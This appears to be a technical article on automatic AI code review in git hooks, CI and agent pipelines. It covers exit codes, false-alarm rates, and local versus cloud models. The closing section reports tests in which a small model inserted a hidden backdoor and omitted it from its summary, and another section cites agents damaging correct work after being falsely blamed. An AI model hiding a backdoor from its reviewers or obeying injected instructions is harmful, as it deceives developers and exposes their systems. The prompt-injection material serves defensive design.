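# Automatic AI code review on the developer's machine: security and reliability of commit hooks and multi-agent pipelines

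## How commits, hooks, AI reviewers and agent pipelines work

Automatic AI code review uses a language model to look for defects in a change to a program. It runs at a fixed point in the developer's routine, without anyone having to start it. The model may be called by a small script on the developer's computer, or by a service that comments on changes once they reach a shared server. Related tools draft the description of a change, update the documentation, or repair the defects they find.

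*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) traces code review back to the formal inspections that Fagan introduced in 1976. Fagan's teams met in person, worked through checklists and in some cases found up to 80% of errors before testing began. Later research showed that reviewers caught most defects while reading alone before the meeting, and meetings gradually gave way to reviews by email and then on web pages. Coding assistants now speed up individual coding tasks by more than 50%, so there is more code to review. AI help with reviewing has had mixed results so far. In one experiment the paper cites, reviewers with AI support raised more minor issues but found no more of the serious ones.

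### From edit to merge

Most developers keep their code in Git, a program that records a project's history as a series of snapshots called commits. The project folder and its history together form a repository. Suppose a developer at an online shop has to make discount codes stop working after their expiry date. The developer edits the function that checks a code, adds a test and corrects a line on the help page. To add these edits to the history, the developer first stages them, which means marking them for inclusion in the next commit. If a file changes again after staging, the version on disk may differ from the staged version that will be committed. A review tool that reads the file from disk may then review the wrong version.

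A pre-commit hook is a program that Git runs on the developer's machine before it records a commit, and that can stop the commit. According to Git's reference page on hooks, the program receives no parameters and only its exit status matters, which is the number every program returns when it finishes. Any number other than zero aborts the commit. The sample hook that comes with Git stops commits that add stray spaces at the ends of lines. A team can instead use a script that sends the staged changes to an AI reviewer, a language model, with or without tools, whose task is to find defects in a code change.

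A script then has to convert the model's prose into an exit status. The check is blocking if a serious finding produces a non-zero status, and advisory if the script prints the findings and returns zero anyway. The script also needs a rule for when the network is down or the model's reply makes no sense. A hook fails open if it counts these cases as a pass, and fails closed if it counts them as a failure.

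A reviewer in the pre-commit hook cannot compare the commit message with the change, because Git runs that hook before it has the message. A reviewer in the commit-msg hook can, because that hook receives the file that holds the message. *Git hooks for AI engineering*, a practical guide, uses the commit-msg hook to reject the vague subject lines that coding agents tend to produce, but concedes that a hook cannot decide whether a message describes the change accurately. That is true of a script with a word list, though a hook that calls a language model could try. The post-commit hook runs after the commit and cannot stop it, so it suits a documentation agent, which might rewrite the rest of the help page to match the new expiry rule. The agent's edits then stay in the project folder until someone commits them too.

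A documentation agent of this sort is a coding agent with a narrow job. A coding agent is a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits code over several steps. The harness is the ordinary software around the model. It loads the model's context, runs its tools and enforces permissions.

The change stays on one computer until the developer pushes it to the shared server, and a pre-push hook can block that step too. Git gives this hook the destination and a list of what will be sent, so a reviewer can read several commits together. The same guide recommends using this hook for wider checks.

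Review normally takes place on the server, where the developer opens a pull request, a proposal to merge a set of changes into a shared branch. The pull request usually starts continuous integration (CI), a server that runs tests and other jobs automatically. An AI reviewer can run as one of those jobs or as a service of the company that hosts the code. In August 2026 GitHub, the largest such host, extended automatic reviews by its own reviewer, Copilot, to pull requests from bots, including Copilot's cloud agent (*Copilot code review*, 2026). About two weeks later, GitHub announced that the reviewer uses a broader set of shell tools to test code and closes its own comments once a later commit addresses them (*Auto-resolution and analysis updates in Copilot code review*, 2026).

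The last check on a change happens at the merge. In an older survey cited by Kamalı and colleagues, three quarters of the GitHub projects required peer review for every contribution, and hosts let a team enforce such a rule by requiring a set number of approvals. Since 1 September 2026, one of those approvals can come from a model, GitHub's Copilot. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), the option is in public preview and off until an administrator turns it on. Cornelißen (2026), in *Copilot darf jetzt Pull Requests freigeben*, distinguishes these approvals, which count towards the required number, from the non-binding opinion that every Copilot review now includes on whether the change is ready. In a repository that requires one approval and has no other rule requiring a human reviewer, the discount-code change could then reach the shared branch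 without a second person having opened it.

### What a hook can reach, and how to skip it

Git runs a hook with the developer's permissions. According to GitHub's guide to hooks in GitHub Desktop, they have access to the same environment variables and tools as Git on the command line. Environment variables often hold passwords and access tokens. The developer's permissions also let a hook open the developer's other projects, the key files used to log in to servers, and the saved logins for cloud accounts.

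How much of this matters for an AI reviewer depends on the harness. If a script sends the staged changes to a model and prints the reply, the model can't open anything else, and the worst it can do is give a bad verdict. A coding agent with a command line can do more harm. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit, warns that many developers run such agents with every action accepted automatically. An attacker who takes control of an agent running this way can do as much damage as with a compromised workstation.

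Hooks are also easy to skip. Adding `--no-verify` to a commit skips both the pre-commit and commit-msg hooks, and adding it to a push skips the pre-push hook, according to the table in adamj.eu's *Git* (2023). GitHub's desktop program shows a "Commit anyway" button after a hook fails, though its guide warns that the team may rely on the check. Skipping a hook is sometimes justified, for example to commit an urgent fix while the review service is down. But a coding agent that can run Git can also add the option. A hook on the developer's machine is therefore only a reminder, which people can choose to ignore. A rule that has to hold for everybody belongs on the server, in a required CI job, an approval rule or a pre-receive hook, which can reject the entire push.

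Hooks also take some work to install on everyone's machine. By default, Git looks for them in a folder inside the repository's hidden `.git` directory, which also holds the local settings. A normal clone (the command that downloads a copy of a repository) copies neither the hooks nor the settings, because hooks and some settings can make Git run arbitrary commands. The security note in Git's docs therefore describes cloning an untrusted project and looking through its history as generally safe. This protection doesn't apply if the `.git` directory itself comes from an untrusted source, for instance inside a zip archive, because Git then runs the commands in it as usual.

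Teams get around the clone rule with Husky, pre-commit (a framework that shares its name with the hook) and Lefthook, which all exist for this purpose, according to the web article *Git 2.54*. They can also use the setting `core.hooksPath` to point Git at a shared folder, but all of a developer's repositories then run exactly the same hooks, according to GitHub's *Highlights from Git 2.54* (2026). Since version 2.54, released in April 2026, developers can instead define hooks in Git's configuration files for one repository, one user or a whole machine. Several hooks can now respond to the same event, and a developer can turn off any one of them without deleting it.

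In each case somebody has to take one deliberate step on each machine. After that, a framework commonly reads its list of checks from a file in the project, so anyone who gets a change to that file merged can alter what runs on every colleague's computer at the next commit. The clone rule therefore protects people much less in a repository whose hooks they have already installed than it does in a stranger's repository.

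### Two meanings of "local"

People call an AI reviewer local when the agent runs on the developer's machine, and also when the model does. Strictly, a model is local if its weights (the numbers that training produced) are run on the user's own hardware, so that code need not go to a provider. Most coding agents on developers' machines are local only in the first sense, because the harness runs on the laptop but sends text to a model in a data centre.

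| Arrangement | Who sees the code | Credentials within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Agent on the developer's machine, model in the cloud | The developer and the model provider, which receives whatever the harness sends: the change, open files, terminal output | The developer's own: environment variables, server keys, cloud logins |
| Agent and model both on the developer's machine | The developer alone, provided the agent's tools send nothing out | The developer's own, just as with a cloud model |
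| Agent and model both remote, as a CI job or review service | The code host, and the model provider if that is a different company | Those of the job: repository tokens and, in a careless set-up, the organisation's secrets and deployment keys |

Running the model on the laptop solves a confidentiality problem, which is why OWASP recommends self-hosted tools for classified, regulated or highly sensitive code. It does not limit what an agent can do once it has started following someone else's instructions. Running everything remotely keeps the agent off the developer's machine, but a CI agent may read pull requests from strangers and may have access to the organisation's secrets while doing so.

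AI tools can also send more code off a laptop than people expect. They read straight from the disk, so listing a file in `.gitignore` keeps it out of the repository but doesn't hide it from them, although some developers assume it does.

### Indirect prompt injection

An AI reviewer has to read text written by other people, some of whom may have written it to influence the reviewer. In an indirect prompt injection, someone plants instructions in content that a model reads as part of its task, and the model follows them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it. In a repository, such a line could be in a code comment, a bug report, an error message or an instruction file, which the harness loads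 as guidance for the agent.

David C's title makes a comparison with an older attack on databases, in which a visitor types part of a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. A language model offers no such separation, because it receives one sequence of text and predicts what comes next, whether a given sentence came from the developer, a file or an attacker.

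Vendors label the parts of that sequence to mark which text comes from the user, which comes from a tool and which is the model's own reasoning. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how these labels affect the model's internal activity. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five labels and trained a simple classifier to tell from that activity which label was present. Because the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only the label's effect. They then ran it on a short conversation about gardening. The model's reasoning scored 85% as reasoning with correct labels and 83% with none. When they labelled the entire conversation as user text, the reasoning passages still scored 85% as reasoning and only 2% as user text, which showed that the style of the writing had more influence than the label.

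Ye and colleagues went beyond the gardening conversation, repeating the measurement across several models and connecting it to behaviour. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, attacks succeeded 2% of the time when measured confusion was lowest and 70% when it was highest. They argue that present defences mostly work by recognising familiar attacks, which would explain why models with near-perfect benchmark scores still fail against patient human testers. David C is similarly pessimistic and calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component that an outsider can persuade to use its privileges. In David C's view, training and filters make this less likely, but designers should assume it will sometimes happen and use ordinary software to restrict what the model can do.

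A successful injection against a chatbot only produces text on the screen, which the user can reject. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) stress in *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* that a coding agent turns the injected text into commands that run with the developer's privileges. The possible damage depends on what else the agent can reach. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025), who coined the term prompt injection, explains that an attacker can steal data when an agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. The third condition is easy to overlook, because data can leak through an image loaded from a web address or a link shown for the user to click. Willison's example is a GitHub connector that could read private repositories and public bug reports, which anyone can file, and could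 open pull requests that showed the private contents to outsiders.

A coding agent behind a commit hook can easily meet all three conditions. It has access to the developer's files, it reads code and documentation from elsewhere, and it usually has a network connection, even when the model itself is local. Removing any one of these blocks the theft, but not every kind of harm. An agent that reads hostile text and can write files could still delete work or weaken a password check without sending any data out.

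For a long time, the usual safeguard was a prompt that asked the developer for approval before each risky action. This is becoming less common. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* reports in a 2026 entry that Anthropic has made auto mode, which skips most of these prompts, the default for several subscription plans in its coding agent Claude Code.

### A pipeline of agents

Some teams divide the work among several agents in a multi-agent pipeline, where each agent has its own role and works from the output of another. A simple pipeline for the discount codes has four agents. A planner reads the request and writes a short plan, and a coder edits the function and the test to fit the plan. A reviewer reads the change and either sends it back or passes it on. A documentation writer then updates the help page from the finished code. The whole pipeline can run in a hook, in a CI job,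 or in a terminal window while the developer does something else.

Agent pipelines are attractive because each agent has a small task and a short text to read. Kamalı and colleagues propose a longer pipeline for pull requests, with stages from writing the description to learning from past reviews, and they keep people at the key decision points. Without those people, each agent depends on the output of earlier agents. Suppose the planner takes "expires on Friday" to mean midnight in London, but the shop is in Los Angeles. The coder follows the plan, the reviewer finds that the code matches it, and the documentation writer tells customers the wrong hour. Hostile text can move down the chain in the same way, so OWASP advises developers to treat one agent's output as untrusted input for the next, and not to let a helper agent inherit all of its parent's permissions.

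Researchers and attackers have tested most of the points where the parts of this automation connect, and the problems they found fall into three risks. Hostile content is text in a repository that takes control of the agent reading it, or settings that run code before any model is involved. Unread changes are edits that reach the shared branch without anyone looking at them, often because the reviewer read the summary and skipped a file the agent changed outside its main task. Compounding mistakes are errors, like the wrong midnight, that later agents build on instead of catching. They are measured by error amplification, which is how much more often mistakes reach the final result in a multi-agent system than with a single agent.

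## A local review hook: what it blocks and what it lets through

A team that wants a language model to review every change has to decide whether the model's findings can block a commit or push. drep, an open-source program by the developer slb350, sends the changed code to a model and also runs the project's linters, which check code against fixed rules such as a ban on unused variables. By default, only the linters' findings block the commit or push. The model's findings appear on the screen, and the user can choose to have them block as well.

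drep 3.0.0 (2026) came out on 4 September. An earlier edition of drep, written in Python, also reviewed pull requests on GitHub, GitLab and Gitea, but the current one connects to no code host. The model can run on the same laptop or in a data centre. drep is therefore always local in the first sense, and local in the second only if the user sets it up that way.

### Why drep divides checks by source

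Some hooks divide findings by severity instead. greybeard's *Pre-commit Integration* describes a hook that blocks a commit when the model rates a concern at or above the team's threshold. This seems reasonable, since a crash matters more than an awkward name, but it makes blocking depend on the model's own judgment of severity.

A linter rule gives the same result every time it runs on the same code, so a team can try it on last year's code, count the false alarms and switch it off if there are too many. A model may rate a flaw major in one run and minor in the next, and a new model or a reworded prompt can shift all the ratings at once. A team could still calibrate a severity threshold on model output, meaning set it so that a known share of the alarms is right, by going through a few hundred old findings and measuring how often the "major" ones were real. It would have to do this again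 after every change of model. The claim on drep's reference page that teams could never calibrate such thresholds is therefore a little too strong.

The software company Rewind tries to avoid the problem by separating the findings from the decision. Its *Review is the bottleneck now* describes a system in which models give each finding a severity and a confidence score, and ordinary tested code then decides whether the company's bot may approve the pull request on its own. The decision rule is predictable, but it still relies on the model's own ratings. PatchProof, another review tool, is stricter than drep because its model can never affect the exit status, even if the user wants it to.

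drep also tries to keep the model's opinions few. Its prompt asks for concrete defects worth fixing before the merge and tells the model to leave out nitpicks, cleanup ideas and far-fetched edge cases. If a finding is wrong, the developer can record that, and drep hides it until someone edits the code around it.

### What counts as a pass

drep has four exit codes. Zero means that every check that should have run did run, and found nothing blocking. One means that there are blocking findings. Two means, in the documentation's words, "Something that should have run did not". Three asks the developer to push again, for a reason that has to do with caching.

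Code 2 guards against a common mistake in home-made hooks. Suppose the online shop's project requires a type checker, and a developer with a new laptop hasn't installed it. A carelessly written script runs nothing, finds no errors and returns zero, so the developer believes the discount-code change passed. drep returns 2, and Git stops the push. It does the same if the model is unreachable or a file is too long for the model to read. The author considers a gate that reports such cases as passes worse than no gate, presumably because people rely on it.

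Because drep fails closed, it blocks a push when the model is unavailable, even though the model's review can't block one. This is less disruptive because drep installs itself as a pre-push hook by default, so a developer who is offline can still commit and couldn't push anyway.

Users can also list several models in order of preference. drep moves on to the next after a timeout or a server error, but not after a rejected key, since switching would hide the broken key. One example in the documentation puts a local model first and a cloud model second. That keeps reviews going, but it sends code to a provider whenever the developer forgets to start the local model. If the code has to stay on the machine, every model on the list must be local.

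Git has already opened its connection to the server when the pre-push hook starts, and the connection may drop during a long review. drep therefore stores finished reviews in a cache. If the cache covers the whole change, the push goes ahead at once. Otherwise drep completes the review, saves it and stops the push with code 3, and a second push goes through quickly. This is clumsy, and a coding agent that pushes by itself needs to be told that code 3 doesn't mean its work has a defect.

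### Why the fixing stops after three rounds

Developers often hand the model's findings to a coding agent, which edits the code and pushes again. The new code needs another review, which may produce new findings, so the cycle may never end. By default, drep allows three such rounds per branch. Reviews that fail or find nothing don't count. After the third round, the linters and cached reviews still work, but any code that needs a fresh review gets exit code 2 until someone raises the limit.

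Some evidence suggests that endless fixing does harm. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tested 14 models in Claude Code by falsely blaming verifiably correct work for a later failure. The agents damaged the correct work in up to 60% of runs, and stronger models often did so after recovering the evidence that supported it. The rate is probably lower for ordinary reviews, because an agent can test many review findings by running the code, whereas it couldn't check these accusations on the spot. Still, each wrong finding is another chance to break something that worked. A limit caps those chances, although drep's documentation gives no measurements to support choosing three over two or five.

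### Keeping code from the model, and the model from the machine

By default, each developer has a private drep configuration, which Git ignores. A company can set rules for everyone by putting a policy file in a system folder that only an administrator can change. The file can cap simultaneous requests and name a marker file. If a repository has that marker at its top level, drep sends none of the repository's code to any model. drep never opens the marker, so nobody can weaken the rule by writing an exception into it. It also checks which repository each file belongs to, so running the review from another folder doesn't get around the rule. If the policy file exists but drep can't read it, the run ends with code 2.

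The administrator controls the rule, but anyone who can commit to the repository can delete the marker. The marker also applies only to drep, so a coding agent open in the same folder can still read everything and send it to its provider. A refused review counts as one that didn't run, so it too returns exit code 2. The linters still run, but a hook that passes this exit code on to Git will stop the push even when they find nothing.

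drep also limits what the reviewer can access. Most of its connections only send text to a model and receive text back. The exception is Codex mode, which lets people use their ChatGPT subscription through OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Codex normally has access to the project's files and the command line, but drep removes that access and runs each review in a fresh, read-only session in an empty directory. It also turns off tools, hooks, memories, the user's settings and project instructions. Without tools, a malicious line in the change can't make Codex run a command, and an instruction file in the repository can't affect how Codex reviews the code.

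A comment inside the change could still cause the model to report nothing. With an advisory reviewer, this attack only suppresses the review's findings, and the linters still run. However, the isolation also prevents the reviewer from opening the rest of the project, so it can't check whether another file already handles the problem it is about to report.

kenn-io's *roborev* makes the other choice. Its review agents can run read-only shell commands to look around the repository, and its documentation recommends it for trusted code only, with a container or virtual machine for anything else.

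### Tools that block on the model's word

local-review (2026) gives the model more power. It sends the change to every coding assistant the developer has logged in to, in parallel, and one of them merges the results into a single report. Major or critical findings produce exit code 2, and the commit stops. (The same number means a missing check in drep, so a script written for one tool will misread the other.) By default, then, several companies receive the code at once.

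If local-review itself fails, its ready-made hook fails open, ignoring the error and letting the commit through. The documentation also suggests calling the tool directly from Husky, where a crash returns a non-zero status and would block the commit unless the team adds its own handling. The effect of a crash can therefore differ between developers' machines. The tool also silently skips any assistant that isn't logged in or can't be reached, so a developer who expects three opinions may get one.

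local-review is more careful about the repository's own settings. It ignores any that would run a program or send the change to a different server, unless the user has declared the repository trusted. House rules for the review do still apply, with a note on the screen that the repository is shaping its own review.

PatchPatrol is a community project that Red Hat does not support, according to a note in the article its developer, Herve Beraud, published on the company's website in March 2026. Because of that article, people sometimes describe it as Red Hat's tool. The model gives each change a score between 0 and 1, and the default threshold is 0.7. According to PatchPatrol's documentation, the command only warns by default but the ready-made hooks block, so a team that tries the command first may not expect the hook to block changes.

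The scale is also reversed in security mode, where a high score means high risk. PatchPatrol labels scores from 0.6 to 0.8 as high risk, so a team that switches to this mode and keeps the threshold of 0.7 will accept some changes labelled high risk.

| Tool | When it runs | Can the model block? | If the review can't run |
|---|---|---|---|
| drep | Before a push, by default | Only if the user opts in | Fails closed |
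| local-review | Before a commit | Yes, on major or critical findings | Its own hook fails open |
| PatchPatrol | Before a commit | Yes with the standard hooks, no with the bare command | Not documented |
| kenn-io's roborev | After a commit, in the background | No | The commit already exists |

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a blocking reviewer catches 60% of defects and wrongly flags 15% of clean commits. If a developer makes 40 commits and 2 contain a real defect, the reviewer raises on average 2 × 0.60 = 1.2 true alarms and 38 × 0.15 = 5.7 false ones. Only 1.2 of 6.9 alarms, or about 17%, are correct.

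The reason is that clean commits outnumber defective ones by 19 to 1, so even a small error rate on the clean ones produces more alarms than the defects can. These variations each change one assumption:

| Assumption changed | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 5.7 | 17% |
| The reviewer catches every defect | 2.0 | 5.7 | 26% |
| It wrongly flags 3% of clean commits | 1.2 | 1.1 | 51% |
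| 10 of the 40 commits are defective | 6.0 | 4.5 | 57% |

Reducing false alarms helps much more than catching every defect. A reviewer is also more useful where defects are common, for example in hurried or poorly tested code.

At the original rates, a developer gets almost five false alarms for every useful one, and has to stop, read the finding and check the code each time. After a week or two, many people will assume, usually correctly, that the next alarm is false too. Git's option for skipping hooks is then the quickest way to get on with the work, and local-review has its own skip switch.

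Git's `--no-verify` option skips the entire hook, including the linters. A noisy model can lead developers to use it and lose the reliable checks too, which is probably the best argument for drep's advisory design. An advisory reviewer with the same rates is wrong just as often, but developers can ignore it without skipping the other checks. The disadvantage is that they may also ignore the 1.2 alarms that were right.

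### What studies of AI reviewers have measured

*Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of how developers respond to AI review comments. It covers 31,073 comments that developers replied to, all written by CodeRabbit, a popular reviewer for pull requests. Developers accepted 36.4% of the comments, discussed 7.3% with colleagues and rejected 56.3%. False positives accounted for 43.3% of the rejections, or about 24% of all the comments in the study. In one case, CodeRabbit warned of an endless loop when loading pages of results, and the developer replied that the server decides when the pages end.

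Another 42% of the rejected suggestions were valid but unwanted, such as adding thorough error handling to a prototype. A blocking hook would have stopped those commits too.

An acceptance rate of 36% is about twice the 17% in the example, but the two figures measure different things, because Lin and colleagues counted comments rather than commits and left out the roughly nine in ten CodeRabbit comments that nobody answered. Developers may have fixed some of those problems without replying and ignored others. The data end in September 2025, and acceptance had been rising by half a percentage point a month, so current tools should do better.

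In *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) studied what AI reviewers miss. They turned 234 comments by human reviewers into tests that failed on the original code and passed once the comment was addressed. Four AI tools then reviewed the same pull requests, and a coding agent revised the code based on their comments. The revised code passed 32% of the tests with Claude Code's comments, 25% with Devin's, 23% with PR-Agent's and 20% with Codex's. The four tools together reached 41.5%.

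These figures somewhat understate the tools' performance. Most of the tests look for particular text in the code, so a different but reasonable repair can fail. On the tests that run the code, the tools scored between 31% and 38%. Human reviewers' comments don't cover every defect, so these scores may not equal the share of defects a hook catches. If they did, the 60% in the example would be too high, and at 38% only about 12% of the hook's alarms would be right. The tools also often found things the reviewers hadn't mentioned, and when Zhang and colleagues checked 92 of the tools' comments by hand, they judged 84% useful.

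The 84% of comments rated useful and the 36% that developers accepted were judged by different standards. Zhang's team asked whether a comment was valid or suggested an improvement, while the developers in Lin's study decided whether to act on it. The 84% is also a rough figure because it comes from six pull requests. About 67% of the CodeRabbit comments were not invalid, counting those that were accepted, discussed, or valid but unwanted, so much of the noise consists of correct remarks that developers did not need at the time.

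*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik et al., 2026) links noise in review comments to whether pull requests, most of them from coding agents, are merged. Projects merged 45.2% of the pull requests that only review agents had commented on, compared with 68.4% of those that only people had commented on. Comments counted as signal if they contained keywords for topics such as crashes, security holes or performance. In 60.2% of the 98 abandoned pull requests reviewed only by agents, at most 30% of the comments were signal.

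The study concludes that noise contributes substantially to abandonment, but its data can't show that. It didn't measure the comments on merged pull requests, which may have been just as noisy. Perhaps people don't look at pull requests that don't interest them, which would leave the bots as the only reviewers. A keyword count can also miss a useful remark made in plain words. The merge rates suggest, though, that a comment from an AI reviewer is a poor substitute for a person's attention.

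Chowdhury and colleagues also recommend narrow reviewers over general ones. Their evidence is weak, since the specialised bot with a perfect score had reviewed only one pull request. *iCodeReviewer* (2025) provides better support. Its reviewer looks only for security problems. During a one-week trial in one production line, developers accepted 84% of its comments on C and C++ code and 71% of those on Java.

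Reported resolution rates for AI review comments vary widely between companies. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) cites a rate near 40% for Google's AutoCommenter, which checks code against written guidelines. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) cites 73.8% at the manufacturer Beko. Developers can also close comments that are false alarms, and the paper warns that closing a comment doesn't prove that anyone fixed the problem.

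None of these field figures measures how often a reviewer flags clean code, which is the rate that matters most in the example. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) comes closest. It tested five models on whether they could tell if short programs met their specifications. The models often rejected correct code even with a minimal prompt, and more elaborate prompts made the problem severe. A hook that prompts for a long, reasoned report may therefore raise more false alarms than one that uses a short question. The models were older and the programs were exercises, so a team should measure the rate on its own commits before letting any model block them. local-review's published benchmark covers noise on clean changes, but its ten cases are far too few to distinguish a rate of 3% from one of 15%.

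### In the hook or in CI

Speed is the usual argument for moving the model out of the hook. DeployHQ's *Using AI in Git Hooks for Pre-Commit Checks* argues that developers will bypass any hook that takes longer than five seconds, so AI review belongs in CI, where it can comment without making anyone wait. DeployHQ sells deployment software and gives no data to support the five-second limit, but the tools' own timings show how hard it is to meet. PatchPatrol's small local model takes about 5 seconds, or 15 on its first run, though such models find fewer problems. A sample run of local-review with two models took 92 seconds, which would add up to about an hour over 40 commits. drep's sample configuration lets a model take up to 30 minutes.

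CI also runs every change in the same environment. Codacy's *Pre-Commit vs CI Quality Gates* points out that auditors need a reproducible record, and that a release should never depend on one developer's laptop setup.

A local hook usually gives feedback only minutes or hours earlier than a reviewer in CI, and both work before deployment. Red Hat's article on PatchPatrol claims, without giving a source, that fixing a vulnerability weeks after deployment costs 30 times more than catching it during development. That comparison doesn't settle whether catching a problem in a hook is cheaper than catching it in CI.

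Those minutes can still matter because the developer remembers the code, and a coding agent can fix a problem before building on top of it. Some mistakes, especially a password in the code, also need to be caught before a push copies them to the server. A pattern-matching scanner such as Gitleaks can detect the password and block the commit without using a model.

A background review keeps most of the benefit without making the developer wait. kenn-io's roborev starts after each commit and reports while the developer keeps working, so slow reviews and false alarms never block anything. It can also pass its findings to an agent that edits the code and commits the fixes. This again requires a limit on the number of rounds, which roborev has.

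Teams can also run checks in both places. *GenAI-based development platform* (2026) uses a checklist for the coding agent, a pre-commit hook, CI jobs and automated pull request reviews, on the grounds that agents don't follow instructions consistently. Fast linters and the password scanner can block commits in the hook, while the model reviews code in the background or on the pull request without blocking. CI should run the linters again because a commit doesn't record whether its author skipped the hook.

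## Running the review model on a laptop: what it finds and how easily it is misled

Some teams can't send their code to a model provider because of a contract, a regulator or a security classification. Until recently, they had little to gain from running a model themselves. Galois' *Privacy vs Power* describes a project for a government contractor, around summer 2025, in which supervising local models took at least as long as writing the code by hand. The models often spent as much time repairing their badly formatted output as working on the problem. A year later, a model on a laptop could report as many security problems as a leading cloud model, though nobody has published how many of the reported problems were real.

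### Four models and two codebases

The security consultancy SRLabs ran this comparison in June 2026 on two production codebases: a financial dashboard with about 150 source files and Voqua, an open-source voting application with about 85. According to Nohl's *Beyond Fable*, all four models worked from the same 600-line review procedure, which covers threat modelling, a dozen security tools and examples of how to rate severity.

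Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5 ran in the cloud. Gemma4-26b and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B ran on a MacBook with 32 GB of memory. Both laptop models are mixtures of experts, which use only a small part of the network for each piece of text. Qwen has 35 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion at a time, so it runs at a tolerable speed.

| Model | Where it ran | Dashboard, one long prompt | Dashboard, focused steps | Voting application |
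|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Cloud | 22 | 43 | 26 |
| GLM-5 | Cloud | 28 | 54 (49 without duplicates) | 19 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Laptop | Not run | 49 | 34 |
| Gemma4-26b | Laptop | 12 | 17 | Not run |

Qwen finished each codebase in under 90 minutes without any help, while Claude needed about six reminders to complete its report.

These are counts of what each model reported, not confirmed defects. A model that raises more false alarms gets a higher count, so Qwen's 49 findings could contain fewer real problems than Claude's 43. Nohl writes that penetration testers and a development team checked the quality of the findings but doesn't say how many they confirmed. Nohl also warns that equal counts don't mean equal ability.

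The comparison also tests the set-ups as much as the models. Claude chose which files to open. Qwen followed detailed instructions written by a newer Claude model and also received the output of ordinary security scanners. SRLabs used three known flaws in the dashboard as an acceptance test, and Qwen found all three only after SRLabs had corrected the script that chose its files. A team reviewing unfamiliar code wouldn't know if its script had left out a file containing a flaw.

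The individual errors are more informative than the totals. Qwen reported that anyone could read the ballot results without logging in but rated this as minor, whereas GLM-5 rated it critical. Qwen also rated the one-time login codes secure three times, although GLM-5 found real faults in them. Claude missed exposed bank identifiers in the dashboard, which Nohl considers arguably the most serious finding for a financial company. It also missed disabled permission checks in five places, which Gemma, the weakest of the four, caught. GLM-5 cited scan results from files that didn't exist.

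SRLabs sorted the models' findings into 53 vulnerability categories, only two of which appeared in the findings of all four models. Gemma was not tested on the voting application, which lowers the overlap somewhat. Still, adding a second model, even a small one, seems to help more than looking for the best single model.

### Smaller questions, more findings

When SRLabs split the review into steps, Claude's findings on the same dashboard rose from 22 to 43. The laptop models got six separate tasks, each specifying the files to read, the searches to run and where to write the result. Separate tasks give a model less to handle at once and prevent it from skipping part of the procedure unnoticed. With one long prompt, Gemma failed to follow its output instructions and gave incomplete results.

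The severity ratings make the improvement look less impressive. Claude's critical findings fell from four to one, while it reported 5 more high-severity problems, 14 more medium-severity ones and 5 informational ones. Perhaps it rated some of the same flaws lower the second time, or the split hid flaws that span several files. The split did hide a flaw from Qwen. The dashboard was writing bank identifiers to the browser's console, but Qwen missed this because the file was in one step and the console check was in another. A narrow question may also encourage a model to report something rather than nothing, and raw counts can't rule this out.

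A review of the whole codebase that takes over an hour should run nightly or before a release. A commit hook could use the same approach on a smaller scale by asking two or three narrow questions about each change, though each extra question makes it more likely that the hook will flag a clean commit.

### What the cloud model still learns

SRLabs recommends dividing the work between a cloud model and a local one, an arrangement it calls "Source-local". The cloud model receives a description of the project: its file list, its database structure, the web addresses the application serves and the outside packages it uses. From this description, the cloud model writes the step-by-step instructions. The local model follows them on the laptop, reading the source code and the scanners' output. The cloud model then merges the findings from all the steps into one report.

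The source files stay on the laptop, but Nohl acknowledges that the description can reveal internal names, the layout of the project and its architecture. A folder named after an unannounced product or a customer reveals that name too. A list of packages with their version numbers shows an attacker which published vulnerabilities to try.

The last stage may be the most sensitive, because it gives the provider a list of unfixed security holes. If a finding quotes the faulty lines as evidence, some source code still reaches the provider unless the team removes the quotations first. The team could instead merge the findings locally and accept a rougher report.

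A large open-weight model could do all three stages on the company's own servers. Nohl suggests GLM-5 for this, though it often cites evidence that doesn't exist. But the hardware is expensive. Galois calculated that DeepSeek R1, another large open-weight model, needs at least five graphics cards with 80 GB of memory each, at $10,000 or more per card.

The model that plans the review also influences what the local model finds. SRLabs had both Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 write instructions for Qwen. With Fable's narrow instructions, Qwen found every known bug and raised one false alarm. With Opus's broader instructions, it missed some of the known bugs but found critical flaws that it hadn't found with Fable's, including a way to stuff the ballot without logging in. Fable has strong restrictions on offensive security work, but it didn't refuse any of the planning for these defensive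 reviews.

### An early test of gpt-oss-20b

Hostile text can still mislead a model that is good at finding bugs. Migdal argued in *The security paradox of local LLMs* (October 2025) that local models are much easier to trick than the best cloud models. Migdal's company, Quesma, had tested gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI.

In the first attack, the prompt asked for a simple web server with a surprise feature it called an "easter egg". The feature was a back door that let a visitor run code on the server, and the prompt told the model not to mention it in its comments or summary. The model complied in 95% of 100 trials with the best version of the prompt and in 86% of 800 trials with other versions. The second attack began with a string of hurried trick questions, then asked for a script that would download a program and run it on the developer's machine. It succeeded 43.5%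 of the time.

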